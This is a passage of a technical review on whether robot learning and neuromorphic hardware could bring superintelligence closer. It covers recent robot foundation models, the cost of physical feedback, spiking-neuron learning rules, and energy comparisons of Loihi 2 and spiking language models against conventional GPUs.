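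Newer models do much more in unfamiliar places. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a model, built by the American company Physical Intelligence, that follows instructions in kitchens and bedrooms it has never seen. The model also folded a T-shirt using a type of robot for which it had no laundry training data, about as well as expert human operators did on their first attempts with that robot. When a person coached it step by step, it also managed a new task, putting a sweet potato into an air fryer.

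The model learned from failures as well as good demonstrations. Mixing them without labels can be harmful. If half the examples go left around a cup and half go right, their average goes straight into it. The team therefore labelled each example with its speed, and people rated its quality from 1 to 5 and marked any mistakes. After training, an operator can ask for a fast attempt with a quality of 5 and no mistakes.

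Another company, Generalist, has reduced the demonstration for a new task to between 3 and 12 seconds, according to Li (2026) in *Gen1.5模型带来重要进展*, a Chinese report. A person performs the task once with hand-held grippers, and the robot then attempts it with the objects in different places, without any change to its connections. After learning to sweep blocks into a bowl with a brush, the robot swept them with a banana when researchers took the brush away. Given a dustpan, it pushed the blocks in with its other hand and tipped them into the bowl. But a demonstration this short can't teach a robot to grasp. Generalist compares it to reminding the model of something it almost knows, and the company's previous model had already used more than 500,000 hours (57 years) of data.

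Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2, released in July 2026, controls a humanoid's whole body and can adapt to a new robot in a few hours. *Google DeepMind’s Gemini Robotics 2 controls whole humanoids* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it was still slow and clumsy at the most delicate tasks. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presents version 2.5, released in November, as more dexterous and reliable. This version succeeded 96% of the time in a picking and packing trial for Mercedes-Benz, according to *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (EconoTimes, 2026). That is impressive for a factory, but packing parts is a narrower test than tidying an unfamiliar kitchen.

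Developers who want reliable robots still collect examples of their own task. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (October 2026) describes a service in which developers upload data and adapt the company's general model to each application. Starting from this model reduces the number of examples they need.

The review *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) points out that imitation also limits a robot to roughly the quality of its demonstrations. Practice can bring lasting improvement beyond that limit. In *π*0.6* (2025), robots made espresso, folded laundry and assembled boxes, then trained on the results of their own attempts. On some of the harder tasks, this more than doubled the work they completed per hour and cut failures by about half.

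People still chose the tasks, judged the attempts, took over when a robot went wrong and put everything back for the next try. A robot that could do all this for itself in an unfamiliar workshop would be much better evidence of self-teaching than one that folds shirts well. A shirt-folding robot is also weak evidence that superintelligence is near, because companies would build one even if superintelligence were a century away.

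### Does physical skill help with anything else?

The clearest transfer in these projects is from language to robots. RT-2 recognised Taylor Swift because it was trained on internet data, and π0.7 started from a version of Gemma 3. Learning to handle objects would be a much stronger candidate for a milestone if it also made models better at algebra or contract law, but none of the results described here shows that it does.

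Video training helps with some tasks beyond controlling a robot, though the two benefits described here both concern things a camera can see. Assran and colleagues attached their encoder, which was trained without any text, to a language model, and the combination answered questions about videos better than other models of its size. In Minecraft, imitation learning worked better when it started from Dreamer 4's world model than from Gemma 3.

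Researchers could test this with an ablation, giving one copy of a language model a year of robot experience and another copy the same amount of extra training on text. Wu and colleagues' results with pictures suggest that practice with objects might help a model plan a building site but not interpret a lease. Acting could add more than pictures do, because it teaches cause and effect, but a model can also learn about causes by changing a program and running it again.

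### The price of physical feedback

Feedback comes much faster in code and mathematics than in physical tasks. AlphaProof generated 100 million proofs. Collecting that many robot demonstrations at the rate Google achieved for RT-2 would take about 1,100 years. Google could finish in 17 months with 10,000 robots instead of 13, but it would also need people to operate them. Robots practising without operators would be faster, but an earlier project described in the review used more than 580,000 real grasps to train the single skill of picking things up.

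A computer can test a program thousands of times at once and discard the failures. When a robot drops a glass, someone has to clean up the pieces and supply another. The robot also can't practise faster than objects fall. But one model can train on the experience of a whole fleet, so the supply of experience grows with the number of robots in use.

World models make learning even more efficient by replacing most real attempts with simulated ones. V-JEPA 2 evaluates about 500 simulated movements a second. But a model can't predict a fact missing from its data, such as how an unfamiliar glue behaves in the cold, until somebody performs a real test.

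### Can a language model direct experiments?

Science and engineering need such tests. Silver and Sutton note that a model trained on the human thought of 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one trained on the thought of 300 years ago would have used Newton's laws. Better reasoning alone could not have replaced Newton's physics with quantum mechanics, because physicists needed measurements that the older theory failed to predict. A superintelligence that outdid the best scientists would also need new measurements.

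A language model wouldn't necessarily need senses of its own to get observations of the physical world. Astronomers study radio waves they can't see, and particle physicists work from detector records. An instrument can deliver its readings as numbers, which a language model can read. Silver and Sutton themselves imagine a scientific agent that monitors sensors, operates a telescope remotely or controls a laboratory's robot arm. OpenAI's protein work came close to this division of labour.

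The arrangement is weakest when something happens that nobody planned to measure. A technician may notice that a sample smells wrong or that a pump sounds different, but a model that receives only the final number can mistake a spoiled experiment for a discovery. More cameras and sensors would help, as would a robot that could investigate. This is a good reason to give a scientific AI access to the physical world, but it doesn't show that the AI must learn to think by moving through that world.

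Robots could make laboratories cheaper and keep them running all night, which would produce more results in the same time. But they can't shorten every experiment. If a drug's side effects appear after two years, the trial has to last two years, and running a thousand trials at once wouldn't reveal them any sooner.

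## How neuromorphic chips compute and learn

A neuromorphic chip is hardware for running neural networks, and it is useful only once a network has learned something. It could bring superintelligence closer by letting networks learn things they can't learn on ordinary chips, or by making them much cheaper to run. Its resemblance to nerve tissue matters only if it leads to one of these benefits.

### Moving data between memory and processor

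In an ordinary computer, memory and processor are separate, so the processor has to fetch numbers from memory before it can calculate with them. Nvidia's H100, a graphics processor (GPU) widely used for language models, has 80 gigabytes of main memory but only 50 megabytes of cache, the fast memory on the processor itself. A model with 10 billion parameters of one byte each takes up 10 gigabytes, 200 times the size of the cache. To produce a token, the chip therefore has to read almost the whole model from main memory, piece by piece. The H100 can read 3.3 terabytes per second, so this takes about 3 milliseconds.

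*More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025) explains that data centres need fewer memory fetches per reply because they answer many users at once. Each time the chip fetches a parameter, it uses that parameter for dozens of replies. A robot that has to react to its own camera can't share fetches in this way.

Neuromorphic chips store connection strengths next to the circuits that use them, and their many simple units stay idle until a signal arrives. If 1,000 artificial neurons each connect to 1,000 others and only 20 are active, a straightforward calculation multiplies all one million connection strengths, mostly by zero. An event-driven chip uses only the 20,000 that belong to active neurons. Newer GPUs can also skip some zeros, so the difference is one of degree.

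The idea goes back to the engineer Carver Mead, who built artificial retinas and cochleas at Caltech in the 1980s. According to *Digital neuromorphic technology* (Furber, 2023), Mead's group started from a similarity between the equations for ions flowing through a neuron and those for charge flowing through a transistor running below its normal switching voltage.

Keeping memory beside the processor limits how much memory a chip can hold. Intel's *Taking Neuromorphic Computing to the Next Level with Loihi 2* describes a research chip with up to 128 cores, each with room for 8,192 neurons and 128 kilobytes of connections. The chip can therefore hold about 16 megabytes of connections, and it has no external memory. Storing a model with 10 billion one-byte parameters would take roughly 600 of these chips. Intel lists this among the technology's weaknesses, because enlarging a network means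 buying more chips.

### How a spiking neuron works

A biological neuron keeps a voltage across its membrane, usually about 60 to 70 millivolts lower inside than outside. Signals from other neurons raise or lower it. If it crosses a threshold, the neuron sends out a brief pulse, or spike. The most common simplified version is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron:

τ dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + RI

V is the voltage and V_rest is its resting value. I is the incoming current, R is the membrane's resistance, and τ determines how slowly the voltage responds. The input RI pushes the voltage up, while the leak, −(V − V_rest), pulls it back towards rest. When V reaches the threshold, the neuron fires and V returns to rest.

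A digital chip calculates the voltage in small time steps. Suppose the resting voltage is −70 millivolts, the threshold is −55 millivolts, the steady input RI is 20 millivolts and τ is 20 milliseconds. With 5-millisecond steps, the voltage changes each step by 5/20, or a quarter, of the equation's right-hand side.

| Time (ms) | Voltage (mV) | Leak + input (mV) | Change (mV) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −70.00 | 0 + 20 = 20.00 | +5.00 |
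| 5 | −65.00 | −5.00 + 20 = 15.00 | +3.75 |
| 10 | −61.25 | −8.75 + 20 = 11.25 | +2.81 |
| 15 | −58.44 | −11.56 + 20 = 8.44 | +2.11 |
| 20 | −56.33 | −13.67 + 20 = 6.33 | +1.58 |
| 25 | −54.75 | Spike, then back to −70 | |

With twice the input, the neuron fires after 10 milliseconds instead of 25. With an input of only 12 millivolts, the voltage levels off at −58 millivolts and the neuron never fires. Because of the leak, weak signals can trigger a spike only if they arrive close together, so the timing of spikes can carry information.

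The artificial neurons in language models leave out this timing. Each one adds up its inputs and produces a single number, which originally stood for how often a real neuron would fire.

### Digital chips, analogue chips and event cameras

Digital neuromorphic chips calculate the voltage with ordinary arithmetic, as in the table. Intel's Loihi 2 and IBM's TrueNorth both work this way. SpiNNaker2, a chip developed in Dresden, has 152 small general-purpose cores that simulate neurons in software. It doesn't have to use spikes, as one of its makers explains in The Next Platform's *Sandia Deploys SpiNNaker2 Neuromorphic System*. Two chips called "neuromorphic" may therefore have little in common.

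Analogue in-memory chips multiply numbers using the electrical properties of their memory elements. Each element has an adjustable conductance, which determines how easily current passes through it. By Ohm's law, the current equals the voltage times the conductance. Suppose a chip applies 0.2 volts to an element with a conductance of 3 units and 0.1 volts to one with a conductance of 5. The currents are 0.6 and 0.5, and a shared wire adds them to give 1.1. The chip has multiplied two inputs by two stored strengths and added the results without moving the strengths out of memory.

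If the first conductance drifts from 3 to 2.7, the answer becomes 1.04. According to *In-Sensor-Memory Computing for Post-Von Neumann Intelligence*, fully analogue designs remain at an early stage mainly because of drift and differences between supposedly identical elements. Furber adds that digital chips behave more consistently and can use the newest manufacturing methods, while analogue circuits are naturally more energy-efficient.

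Chik (2026), in *Chinese team’s brain-mimicking chip ‘up to 478 times faster than Nvidia GPU’*, reports on an analogue chip that stores data and computes in the same memory array. The team presents it as a tool for modelling brain structures in real time, a very different task from training a language model.

Event cameras are sensors that supply data to a network but don't learn. An ordinary camera with a million pixels, taking 30 pictures a second, records 30 million pixel values every second, even in an empty corridor. Each pixel in an event camera sends a signal only when the light reaching it changes. If somebody walks down the corridor, the signals come mostly from the moving edges of the body. Riaz notes in *Could brain-inspired computers run on the same amount of power* that these cameras handle fast motion without blur and that people already use them to track objects in space.

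### Counting neurons

In April 2024 Intel announced Hala Point, a machine about the size of a microwave oven that contains 1,152 Loihi 2 chips. Intel delivered it to Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. Zhejiang University in China followed in August 2025 with Darwin Monkey, which has 960 of the university's Darwin 3 chips. The table compares their published figures with estimates for the human brain.

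| System | Neurons | Synapses (connections) | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hala Point | 1.15 billion | 128 billion | At most 2,600 watts |
| Darwin Monkey | Over 2 billion | Over 100 billion | About 2,000 watts |
| Human brain | 86 billion | 100–1,000 trillion | About 20 watts |

The brain has about 75 times as many neurons as Hala Point and at least 780 times as many synapses. Hala Point has room for about 111 synapses per neuron, while Olin-Ammentorp estimates that the brain has roughly 6,000.

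The figures for these machines are maximum capacities and don't show how much of the hardware a working network uses. Hala Point's 128 billion synapses would have to share about 18 gigabytes of memory if each core has the 128 kilobytes given in Intel's description of the chip. That leaves little more than one bit per synapse, so a network using all of them would need extremely coarse connection strengths or would have to reuse the same strengths many times. Intel measured Hala Point's efficiency by feeding a network random noise, which is adequate for measuring speed but doesn't show whether the machine can perform a useful task.

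Neuron counts for systems built from SpiNNaker2 chips vary widely by source. The machine at Dresden's technical university has over five million cores, according to TU Dresden's *Milestone for energy-efficient AI systems* (2025). Vogginger (2025), in *The SpiNNaker2 neuromorphic system for large-scale brain simulation and energy-efficient AI*, says this machine can simulate up to 5 billion neurons in real time, or about 1,000 per core. A much smaller system ordered for Leipzig University has 656,640 cores, and BeBeez's *SpiNNcloud to deploy world’s largest neuromorphic supercomputer at Leipzig University* (2025) gives it at least 10.5 billion neurons, or 16,000 per core.

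A core can simulate many simple neurons or a few detailed ones, which may explain the difference. *Sparxity brings sparse computing to Jülich* (Peddie, 2026) describes a new German system, JUBIS, with the same number of cores as the Leipzig order. JUBIS would have about 0.66 billion neurons by Dresden's way of counting and over 10 billion by Leipzig's.

Even an accurate neuron count would be a poor measure of ability. An African elephant has about three times as many neurons as a person, but most of them are in the cerebellum, which helps to control movement. A network's abilities depend on how its neurons connect and what they have learned. In *Neuromorphic computing at scale*, a 2025 review in *Nature*, Kudithipudi, Schuman and colleagues accept neuron counts as an intuitive measure of engineering progress but say that they miss much of what is distinctive about neuromorphic systems.

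### Learning from the timing of spikes

Some neuromorphic chips can't learn while they run. *BrainFreeze* compares five large designs and lists two, TrueNorth and Stanford's Neurogrid, as unable to change their connections while running. Only some neuromorphic computers therefore have the plasticity that TechTarget says researchers value in them.

Chips that do learn usually rely on local rules, which use only information available at the synapse itself. The best known is spike-timing-dependent plasticity, which strengthens a synapse when the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one and weakens it when the order is reversed. In a simple version, the size of the change is:

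|Δw| = A · e^(−Δt/τ)

Here Δt is the time between the two spikes, A is the largest possible change, and τ controls how quickly the effect fades as Δt grows. If A is 0.1 and τ is 20 milliseconds, the synapse strengthens by 0.061 when the sender fires 10 milliseconds before the receiver, but by only 0.005 when it fires 60 milliseconds before.

This rule strengthens inputs that predict a neuron's activity, whether or not that activity was useful. If a robot's neurons fire in a pattern that drives the robot into a wall, the rule strengthens that pattern like any other.

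A three-factor rule adds a signal for success or failure. The two spikes leave a temporary trace at the synapse, and the chip multiplies this trace by a reward. If the trace is 0.061, a reward of +1 strengthens the synapse by 0.061, −1 weakens it by the same amount, and 0 leaves it unchanged. This is a form of reinforcement learning, so a person or another system still has to decide the rewards, such as −1 for hitting the wall.

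The rule also assigns credit poorly. If a million synapses were active before the crash, a single reward signal penalizes them all, including those that were steering the robot away. Intel's first Loihi chip could only broadcast rewards widely. Loihi 2 can send a different signal to each neuron, which lets it approximate backpropagation, the method that trains language models by calculating how each connection contributed to an error.

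### Training with surrogate gradients

Backpropagation doesn't work directly on spikes. It calculates how a tiny change in a connection would affect the loss, and for a spiking neuron there is nearly always no effect. If a neuron's voltage peaks at −57 millivolts and its threshold is −55, a slightly stronger input still won't make it fire. The gradient is therefore zero and doesn't indicate whether to strengthen or weaken the connection.

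Neftci, Mostafa and Zenke (2019), in *Surrogate Gradient Learning in Spiking Neural Networks*, introduced many researchers to a way around this. The network still runs with real spikes, but the training calculation pretends that each neuron responds smoothly. A common choice for the pretended slope is:

slope = 1 / (1 + k|V − V_threshold|)²

With k set to 1 per millivolt, the slope is 0.11 for a neuron 2 millivolts short of firing and 0.004 for one at rest, 15 millivolts short. Training therefore concentrates on neurons that nearly fired or barely fired.

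The method has allowed spiking networks to learn much larger tasks. *Bridging Brains and Machines* (Shankar, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes versions that work on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. One version improved accuracy by about two percentage points while changing only some of the connections at each step.

But the full method records every neuron's state at every time step and sends errors backwards through that record. This suits a GPU much better than a chip with small, separate memories. *Gradient-Free Training of Spiking Neural Networks via Low-Rank Evolution Strategies* (2026) calls the method unsuitable for neuromorphic hardware for this reason. Developers can instead train the network on ordinary hardware and then copy it to the neuromorphic chip, which Intel's software supports.

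Reduced versions of gradient-based training run on neuromorphic hardware. *On-chip Few-shot Learning with Surrogate Gradient Descent on a Neuromorphic Processor* (2019) presents one that learns from a few examples. *Gradient-based methods for spiking physical systems* (2023) reports successful training on BrainScaleS-2, a system with analogue neurons. The network sorted points by their position in a yin-yang symbol, a much simpler task than classifying ImageNet images.

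### What neuromorphic chips have learned

The first Loihi chip learned to recognise smells, objects and hand gestures. In *Online Continual Learning on Intel Loihi 2* (2025, results updated in October 2026), Hajizada, Rager and colleagues report the most thorough test of learning on the chip's successor. They describe their system as the first on Loihi 2 that keeps learning from a stream of examples, seeing each one only once.

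The system learns to recognise household objects from video. An ordinary network running on a GPU first turns each frame into 1,280 numbers. That network had already learned to process images, and it stays fixed throughout. On Loihi 2, each "prototype" neuron stores one remembered example in its connections. When a new frame arrives, every prototype's voltage starts at a level equal to its similarity to the frame, then climbs at a steady rate:

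steps until firing = (threshold − similarity) / climb per step

Suppose the threshold is 1 and the voltage climbs by 0.05 per step. A mug prototype with a similarity of 0.9 fires after 2 steps, and a bowl prototype with a similarity of 0.7 would fire after 6. The mug prototype fires first and inhibits the rest, so the system classifies the object as a mug. If no prototype fires in time, the system treats the object as new and stores it in an unused neuron.

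After seeing one video of each of 40 objects, the system identified 55.4% of test images correctly. After 25 videos of each, it identified 90.0%. It also forgot less than a network that simply kept training on new data as it arrived. With one video per object, the system's accuracy on an object fell by an average of 13 percentage points from its peak, compared with 65 points for the other network.

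This is progress on lasting updates, the part of self-teaching that deployed language models mostly lack. But the system learned only which stored example belongs to which name. It could not get better at processing images, because the network that did this never changed. A separate computer also compared each answer with the correct label. Since every prototype must be able to inhibit every other, 300 prototypes need about 90,000 connections, and 3,000 would need 9 million.

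Hajizada and colleagues also ran nearly the same algorithm on an ordinary processor, which is the right comparison for judging the chip's contribution. The ordinary version reached 93.0% after 25 videos, three percentage points more than Loihi 2, and another conventional method reached 96.2%. Loihi 2 scored lower partly because its settings saved time and energy by storing fewer prototypes. Its advantage was mainly that it used less energy. This kind of continual learning therefore doesn't require neuromorphic hardware, and the hardware didn't improve the learning.

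The experiment also tested which brain-like features made the chip faster. Running the learning step once per frame instead of at every time step made the whole process 5.6 times as fast. Changing only the winning neuron's connections, as a brain might, saved no time because the chip still had to read all the other connections.

No result described here shows a neuromorphic system learning across many fields. Darwin Monkey's makers say it is the first machine of its kind that can reason at an advanced level and also see, hear, use language and learn, according to insideHPC's *Chinese Researchers Unveil ‘Brain-Like’ Computer with 2 Billion Pulsed Neurons* (2025). It runs a brain-inspired version of a DeepSeek language model that can reason and solve mathematical problems, but Zhejiang University's *World’s first 2-billion-neuron brain-inspired computer unveiled by ZJU* (2025) mentions only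 running the model, not training it on the machine. A machine can run a trained model with broad abilities without having learned any of them itself. Intel describes language models that learn continuously on neuromorphic chips as a hope for the future.

### The argument from likeness to the brain

Many people expect more from these chips than the experiments have shown, because the brain is intelligent and the chips resemble it. Zhejiang University calls Darwin Monkey a "stepping stone" towards AGI, saying that it imitates the brain's reasoning and runs faster. *Neuromorphic computing* (Dickman, 2025) describes researchers who see today's machines as proof that the approach can reach the complexity of a human brain. One of them argues that once a factory can make one artificial neuron, making a million is not much harder.

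The human brain proves that general intelligence is physically possible on about 20 watts, but its existence doesn't show which of its many features matter. A mouse's brain also has spikes, synapses and memory located next to computation. Those features can't explain why people do mathematics and mice don't, though they might still be necessary for both human and mouse intelligence.

A complete copy of the brain would avoid this problem. The philosopher David Chalmers argued in 2010 that the brain is a machine, so a sufficiently accurate emulation of it would be intelligent too. Nobody would need to know which features matter, because the emulation would include them all. Neuromorphic chips copy only a few of those features, so this argument doesn't apply to them. Chalmers also pointed out that emulating brains ever more accurately would not by itself produce anything more intelligent than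 a brain, so superintelligence would require some further method of improvement.

Adding more artificial neurons helps meet only one of Bostrom's requirements for imitating the brain, powerful hardware. It doesn't provide the network's initial structure. Researchers have not yet mapped all the connections in any mammal's brain, so Darwin Monkey's simulation of a macaque can't copy a real macaque's wiring. It also doesn't match the number of neurons in a macaque's brain, which is about 6 billion.

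Shankar and colleagues make a fuller case for neuromorphic hardware as part of a route to AGI. They propose building on changeable synapses, sparse spikes and the brain's way of combining the senses. They also argue that successful parts of language models resemble the brain, and compare attention, which lets a model weigh different parts of its input, to processes in the cortex. If that comparison is right, it weakens the case for special hardware, because language models got their attention mechanism on GPUs. Most of the work would be in solving the problems they list as open, which include combining spikes with large general-purpose models, lifelong learning without forgetting, and joining language to physical action.

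Kudithipudi and colleagues are more cautious in their *Nature* review, although several of them design neuromorphic systems. They write that the brain-like features "do not offer a magical solution" and that conventional engineering could achieve the same improvements, but they think copying evolution may be quicker. They also question whether neurons and synapses are the right level of detail to copy, since a more lifelike algorithm doesn't always perform better.

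Sceptics compare copying the brain to gluing feathers onto an aeroplane. Language models partly support this view. Their networks of adjustable connections were inspired by biology, but their neurons don't spike, and they learn by backpropagation on hardware that separates memory from processor. One of these models, Claude, still helped produce the proof of the Riemann hypothesis announced in November 2026, so mathematics at that level doesn't require neuromorphic chips.

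A company can copy a digital model's connections exactly and run thousands of identical copies. This can be an advantage over brains, which nobody can copy this way. Analogue chips lose some of this advantage because the same settings may behave differently on another chip.

Olin-Ammentorp gives a more convincing reason to keep studying the brain than general likeness, because it concerns an ability that existing AI lacks. People learn quickly from experience, without separate phases for training and use, and language models don't. Olin-Ammentorp therefore recommends borrowing the brain's dense memory and its ability to learn in place, rather than trying to beat GPUs at multiplication. Researchers still need to find a learning rule that works.

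Supporters can also reply that the contest has been unfair. Kudithipudi and colleagues cite the "hardware lottery", the idea that some methods win because they suit the available hardware, not because they are better. Spiking networks may have suffered because they had no hardware that suited them as well as GPUs suit backpropagation. But a shortage of hardware can't be the whole explanation. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012, needed only two GPUs. Neuromorphic researchers now have machines with thousands of chips, yet Kudithipudi and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the field was still waiting for its own "AlexNet moment".

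## Do neuromorphic chips save energy, and would it matter?

Neuromorphic chips have not yet learned anything that ordinary chips can't. They could still bring superintelligence closer by making computation cheaper, or by allowing more of it with the same electricity supply. Researchers often estimate the energy saving by counting the multiplications that spikes avoid, which leaves out the energy a chip uses to move data. Some also compare a spiking network with an ordinary network that uses far more numerical precision than it needs.

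### Matching a spiking network with an ordinary one

Yan, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Reconsidering the Energy Efficiency of Spiking Neural Networks Inference from Analytical Perspectives*, pair each spiking network with an ordinary "twin" that can express the same information. A spiking neuron that has T time steps to respond can fire anywhere from 0 to T times, so it has T + 1 possible outputs. An ordinary neuron can send the same output as a single number, using

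bits = ⌈log₂(T + 1)⌉

The brackets mean rounding up. With seven time steps there are eight possible outputs, and three bits are enough to tell them apart. The twins have the same layout and equally precise connection strengths, and they perform almost as well as each other. On one set of small photographs, a spiking network with seven time steps identified 93.11% correctly, and its three-bit twin identified 93.09%.

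When a spike arrives, the chip only has to add the connection's strength to the receiving neuron's voltage. If neurons fire in 20% of time steps, each connection needs an average of 7 × 0.2 = 1.4 additions over seven steps. At a 5% rate, it needs 0.35. The ordinary twin does at most one multiplication and one addition per connection, and it can skip inputs that are zero. If 80% are zero, it averages 0.2 of each per connection. At the 5% rate, the spiking network therefore uses less energy on arithmetic if a multiplication and an addition together take more than 1.75 times the energy of an addition alone. At the 20% rate, they would have to take more than seven times as much.

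But arithmetic uses a small part of the total energy. Yan and colleagues assume that an addition takes about 0.05 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while sending one spike to a neighbouring part of the chip takes 3 picojoules. Sending a spike takes this much energy because the chip must also send the spike's address and route it. If the chip instead sends every bit in a fixed order, including zeros, each bit takes only 0.25 picojoules. The table applies these figures to the example, using whichever way of sending signals takes less energy in each case.

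| | Ordinary, 3 bits | Spiking, 5% rate | Spiking, 20% rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic per connection | 0.2 multiplications with additions | 0.35 additions | 1.4 additions |
| Energy to move signals, per connection | 0.75 pJ | 1.05 pJ | 1.75 pJ |

At the 5% rate, moving the spikes takes about 50 times as much energy as adding them up. At the 20% rate, sending spikes one by one would take 4.2 picojoules, so sending all seven time steps in order uses less energy, even though some contain no spike. But the chip is then no longer event-driven, which was supposed to be how it saved energy.

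Both chips use energy to fetch connection strengths from memory, and a spiking chip must also read and update every neuron's voltage at every time step. With all of this included, Yan and colleagues calculate that a spiking network uses less energy than its non-spiking twin only if its spike rate is below about 30% with one time step, about 8% with three, or about 5.7% with five. The limit falls because each extra time step adds spikes, while the number of bits the twin needs grows slowly.

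Yan and colleagues then measured spike rates in working networks and put them into the same formulas. An image-recognition network with three time steps had a spike rate of 5.5% and used about 1% less energy than its twin, but it identified only 82% of the small photographs correctly. With seven time steps, its accuracy rose to 93% and its spike rate to 8.2%, but it used 2.2 times as much energy as its twin.

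Language models did worse because their neurons are much more active. When they classified sentences as positive or negative, spike rates were above 30%. At such rates, both twins use the least energy by sending everything in order, so the ratio of the spiking model's energy use to its twin's is close to the number of time steps divided by the number of bits. With seven time steps and three bits, the ratio is about 2.3. A spiking version of Meta's Llama-2 with 7 billion parameters and 15 time steps used 3.8 times as much energy as its twin. With one time step, the twins used equal energy, but the spiking model's accuracy on the sentence test was 67%, compared with about 90% for three time steps.

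These are calculations, not measurements of finished chips, and for the image networks they depend heavily on the energy needed to send a spike. The figure of 3 picojoules comes from Intel's first Loihi chip, and it means that a bit sent as a spike takes 12 times as much energy as a bit sent in order. Under that assumption, the spiking network used less energy than its twin in only one of the 12 tests with the photographs. It would use less in 11 of them if spikes took only four times as much energy per bit, and in all 12 if they took the same amount. A better code for the spikes also helps. When each active neuron fired exactly once and its timing carried the information, the spiking network used less energy in seven of the 12 tests, even with the 12-fold difference per bit. However, Yan and colleagues leave out the energy for scheduling events, which may make the spiking chips look more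 efficient than they are.

Spiking is therefore most likely to save energy when time windows are short, spikes are rare and delivering each spike takes little energy. Event cameras fit these conditions well because they send almost no data when nothing moves. Language models fit them less well because they have something to process at every token.

### A language model on Loihi 2

A chip can also exploit memory beside the processor without relying on rare spikes. *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (Abreu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes an unusual language model with 370 million parameters, chosen to suit the chip, running this way. In each of the model's large tables of connection strengths, every value is −c, 0 or c, so the chip can add, subtract or skip instead of multiplying. The model also replaces attention to all earlier tokens with a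 running summary of fixed size, which each Loihi chip can keep in its own memory.

The model has 24 layers of the same design, and the team put each one on its own chip. They compared this system with conventional models of similar size on Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots and other devices that run AI locally. They also ran their model on an H100, a data-centre processor. The table gives results for sequences of 1,000 tokens. Reading takes less energy than writing because a chip can process many tokens of an existing text at once but must finish each new token before starting the next.

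| Model and hardware | Tokens written per second | Energy per token written | Energy per token read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 370 million parameters, 24 Loihi 2 chips | 41.5 | 405 mJ | 3.7 mJ |
| Llama-style, 400 million, Jetson | 14.9 | 719 mJ | 7.8 mJ |
| Qwen2, 500 million, Jetson | 14.0 | 785 mJ | 13.9 mJ |
| 370 million parameters, H100 | 13.3 | 10,100 mJ | 5.3 mJ |

The Loihi system generated tokens 2.8 times as fast as the Llama-style model on the Jetson. It drew more power, about 17 watts compared with 11, but used 44% less energy per token because it finished each one so much sooner. It also started answering a 500-token input after 99 milliseconds, compared with 659 for the Llama-style model. People would notice the longer delay in a voice assistant.

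Abreu and colleagues call their Loihi figures preliminary estimates, but they measured the power of the 24-chip system directly. They calculated its speed from the measured length of each processing step. The two layers that convert tokens to numbers and back were not running on the chips, and the team expects the second to need seven more chips, so a complete system would draw more power. They also give a figure of 59 millijoules per token, extrapolated from a single chip. The 24-chip figure is almost seven times as high, partly because the chips have to communicate. The team hopes further work will bring it down towards 59.

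The model was also much less capable than Qwen2. It averaged 39.6% on six tests of common sense and general knowledge, compared with 51.1% for Qwen2 and about 33% for guessing. Adapting the model to Loihi's less precise arithmetic did not lower its score in a trial on a GPU, so the chip does not explain the gap. A conventional model of the same size, from the group that designed the three-value model, scored 41.1%, which suggests that most of Qwen2's lead comes from its training and larger size.

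It is unclear whether the chip or the model saved the energy. The best way to find out would be to run the same model on both small computers, but the Jetson did not support the software that the three-value model needed. The Jetson models also used 16-bit numbers throughout, while the Loihi model's connection strengths needed at most eight bits. Some of the saving may therefore come from simpler arithmetic or the fixed-size summary, which other chips could also use.

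The H100 did run the same model, and used 25 times as much energy per token written. But the team gave it one user at a time, which wastes most of a large processor's capacity. Data centres share each memory fetch among many users. If the H100 could serve 25 users at the same speed with little extra power, its energy per token would match the Loihi system's. The Loihi system might gain from more users too, since only one of its 24 chips works at any moment while it writes for a single user. Nobody has published a comparison of these two systems serving many users, but the reading results give some indication. When reading an input of 16,000 tokens, which can be processed in parallel, the H100 used 0.9 millijoules per token, about a quarter of the Loihi system's 3.7.

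This is the strongest evidence so far that neuromorphic hardware can run a language model efficiently. But it applies to small models serving one person locally, and the models that matter most for superintelligence are much larger and serve millions of people.

### A "spiking" model trained on ordinary chips

*SpikingBrain2.0* (Pan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model with 5 billion parameters, though its name might suggest a brain-like computer. The team made the model by converting Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, and also made a version that accepts images. The two conversions took fewer than 7,000 hours of processor time on Nvidia A100 GPUs. For the first version, described in *SpikingBrain* (Pan, Feng and colleagues, 2025), the team converted an older Qwen model and also trained on ordinary GPUs, made by the Chinese company MetaX. Both models got most of their knowledge from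 Qwen's original training on conventional hardware.

The 2026 model uses spikes to encode numbers in binary. The number 5 is 101 in binary, so the neuron fires in the steps for 4 and 1 but not in the step for 2. Seven steps can represent every whole number from 0 to 127, whereas counting spikes would take 127 steps. About 64% of the steps are silent and need no addition, so each connection needs about 2.5 additions on average (7 × 0.36).

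This code avoids the long time windows that made spiking language models use so much energy in Yan and colleagues' calculations. But Yan and colleagues describe almost the same procedure, processing each number one bit at a time and skipping the zeros, as a way to run an ordinary network. If it saves energy, engineers could use it without reference to the brain.

Pan and colleagues designed a spiking circuit for multiplying matrices (tables of numbers) and compared it with a conventional eight-bit design in simulation. The spiking circuit needed 70.6% less area and, at one clock speed, 46.5% less power. However, a matrix multiplier is only one part of a chip, and lower power doesn't guarantee lower energy use. A circuit that draws half the power but takes twice as long uses the same energy, and the spiking circuit receives each number over several steps. The design looks promising for small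 devices, where space is limited, but the energy saved per answer is still unknown.

The conversion also made the model less capable. It averaged 66.3 on eight general tests, compared with 69.6 for Qwen3-4B. The gap was much wider on difficult mathematics, where the reasoning version solved 33% of the 2024 AIME problems, rising to 47% after further training, while Qwen's own reasoning version solved 77%. Writing the numbers as spikes caused very little of this loss, since it lowered the average on another set of general tests by only 0.7%. Pan and colleagues attribute the mathematics gap mainly to a lack of hard enough training problems.

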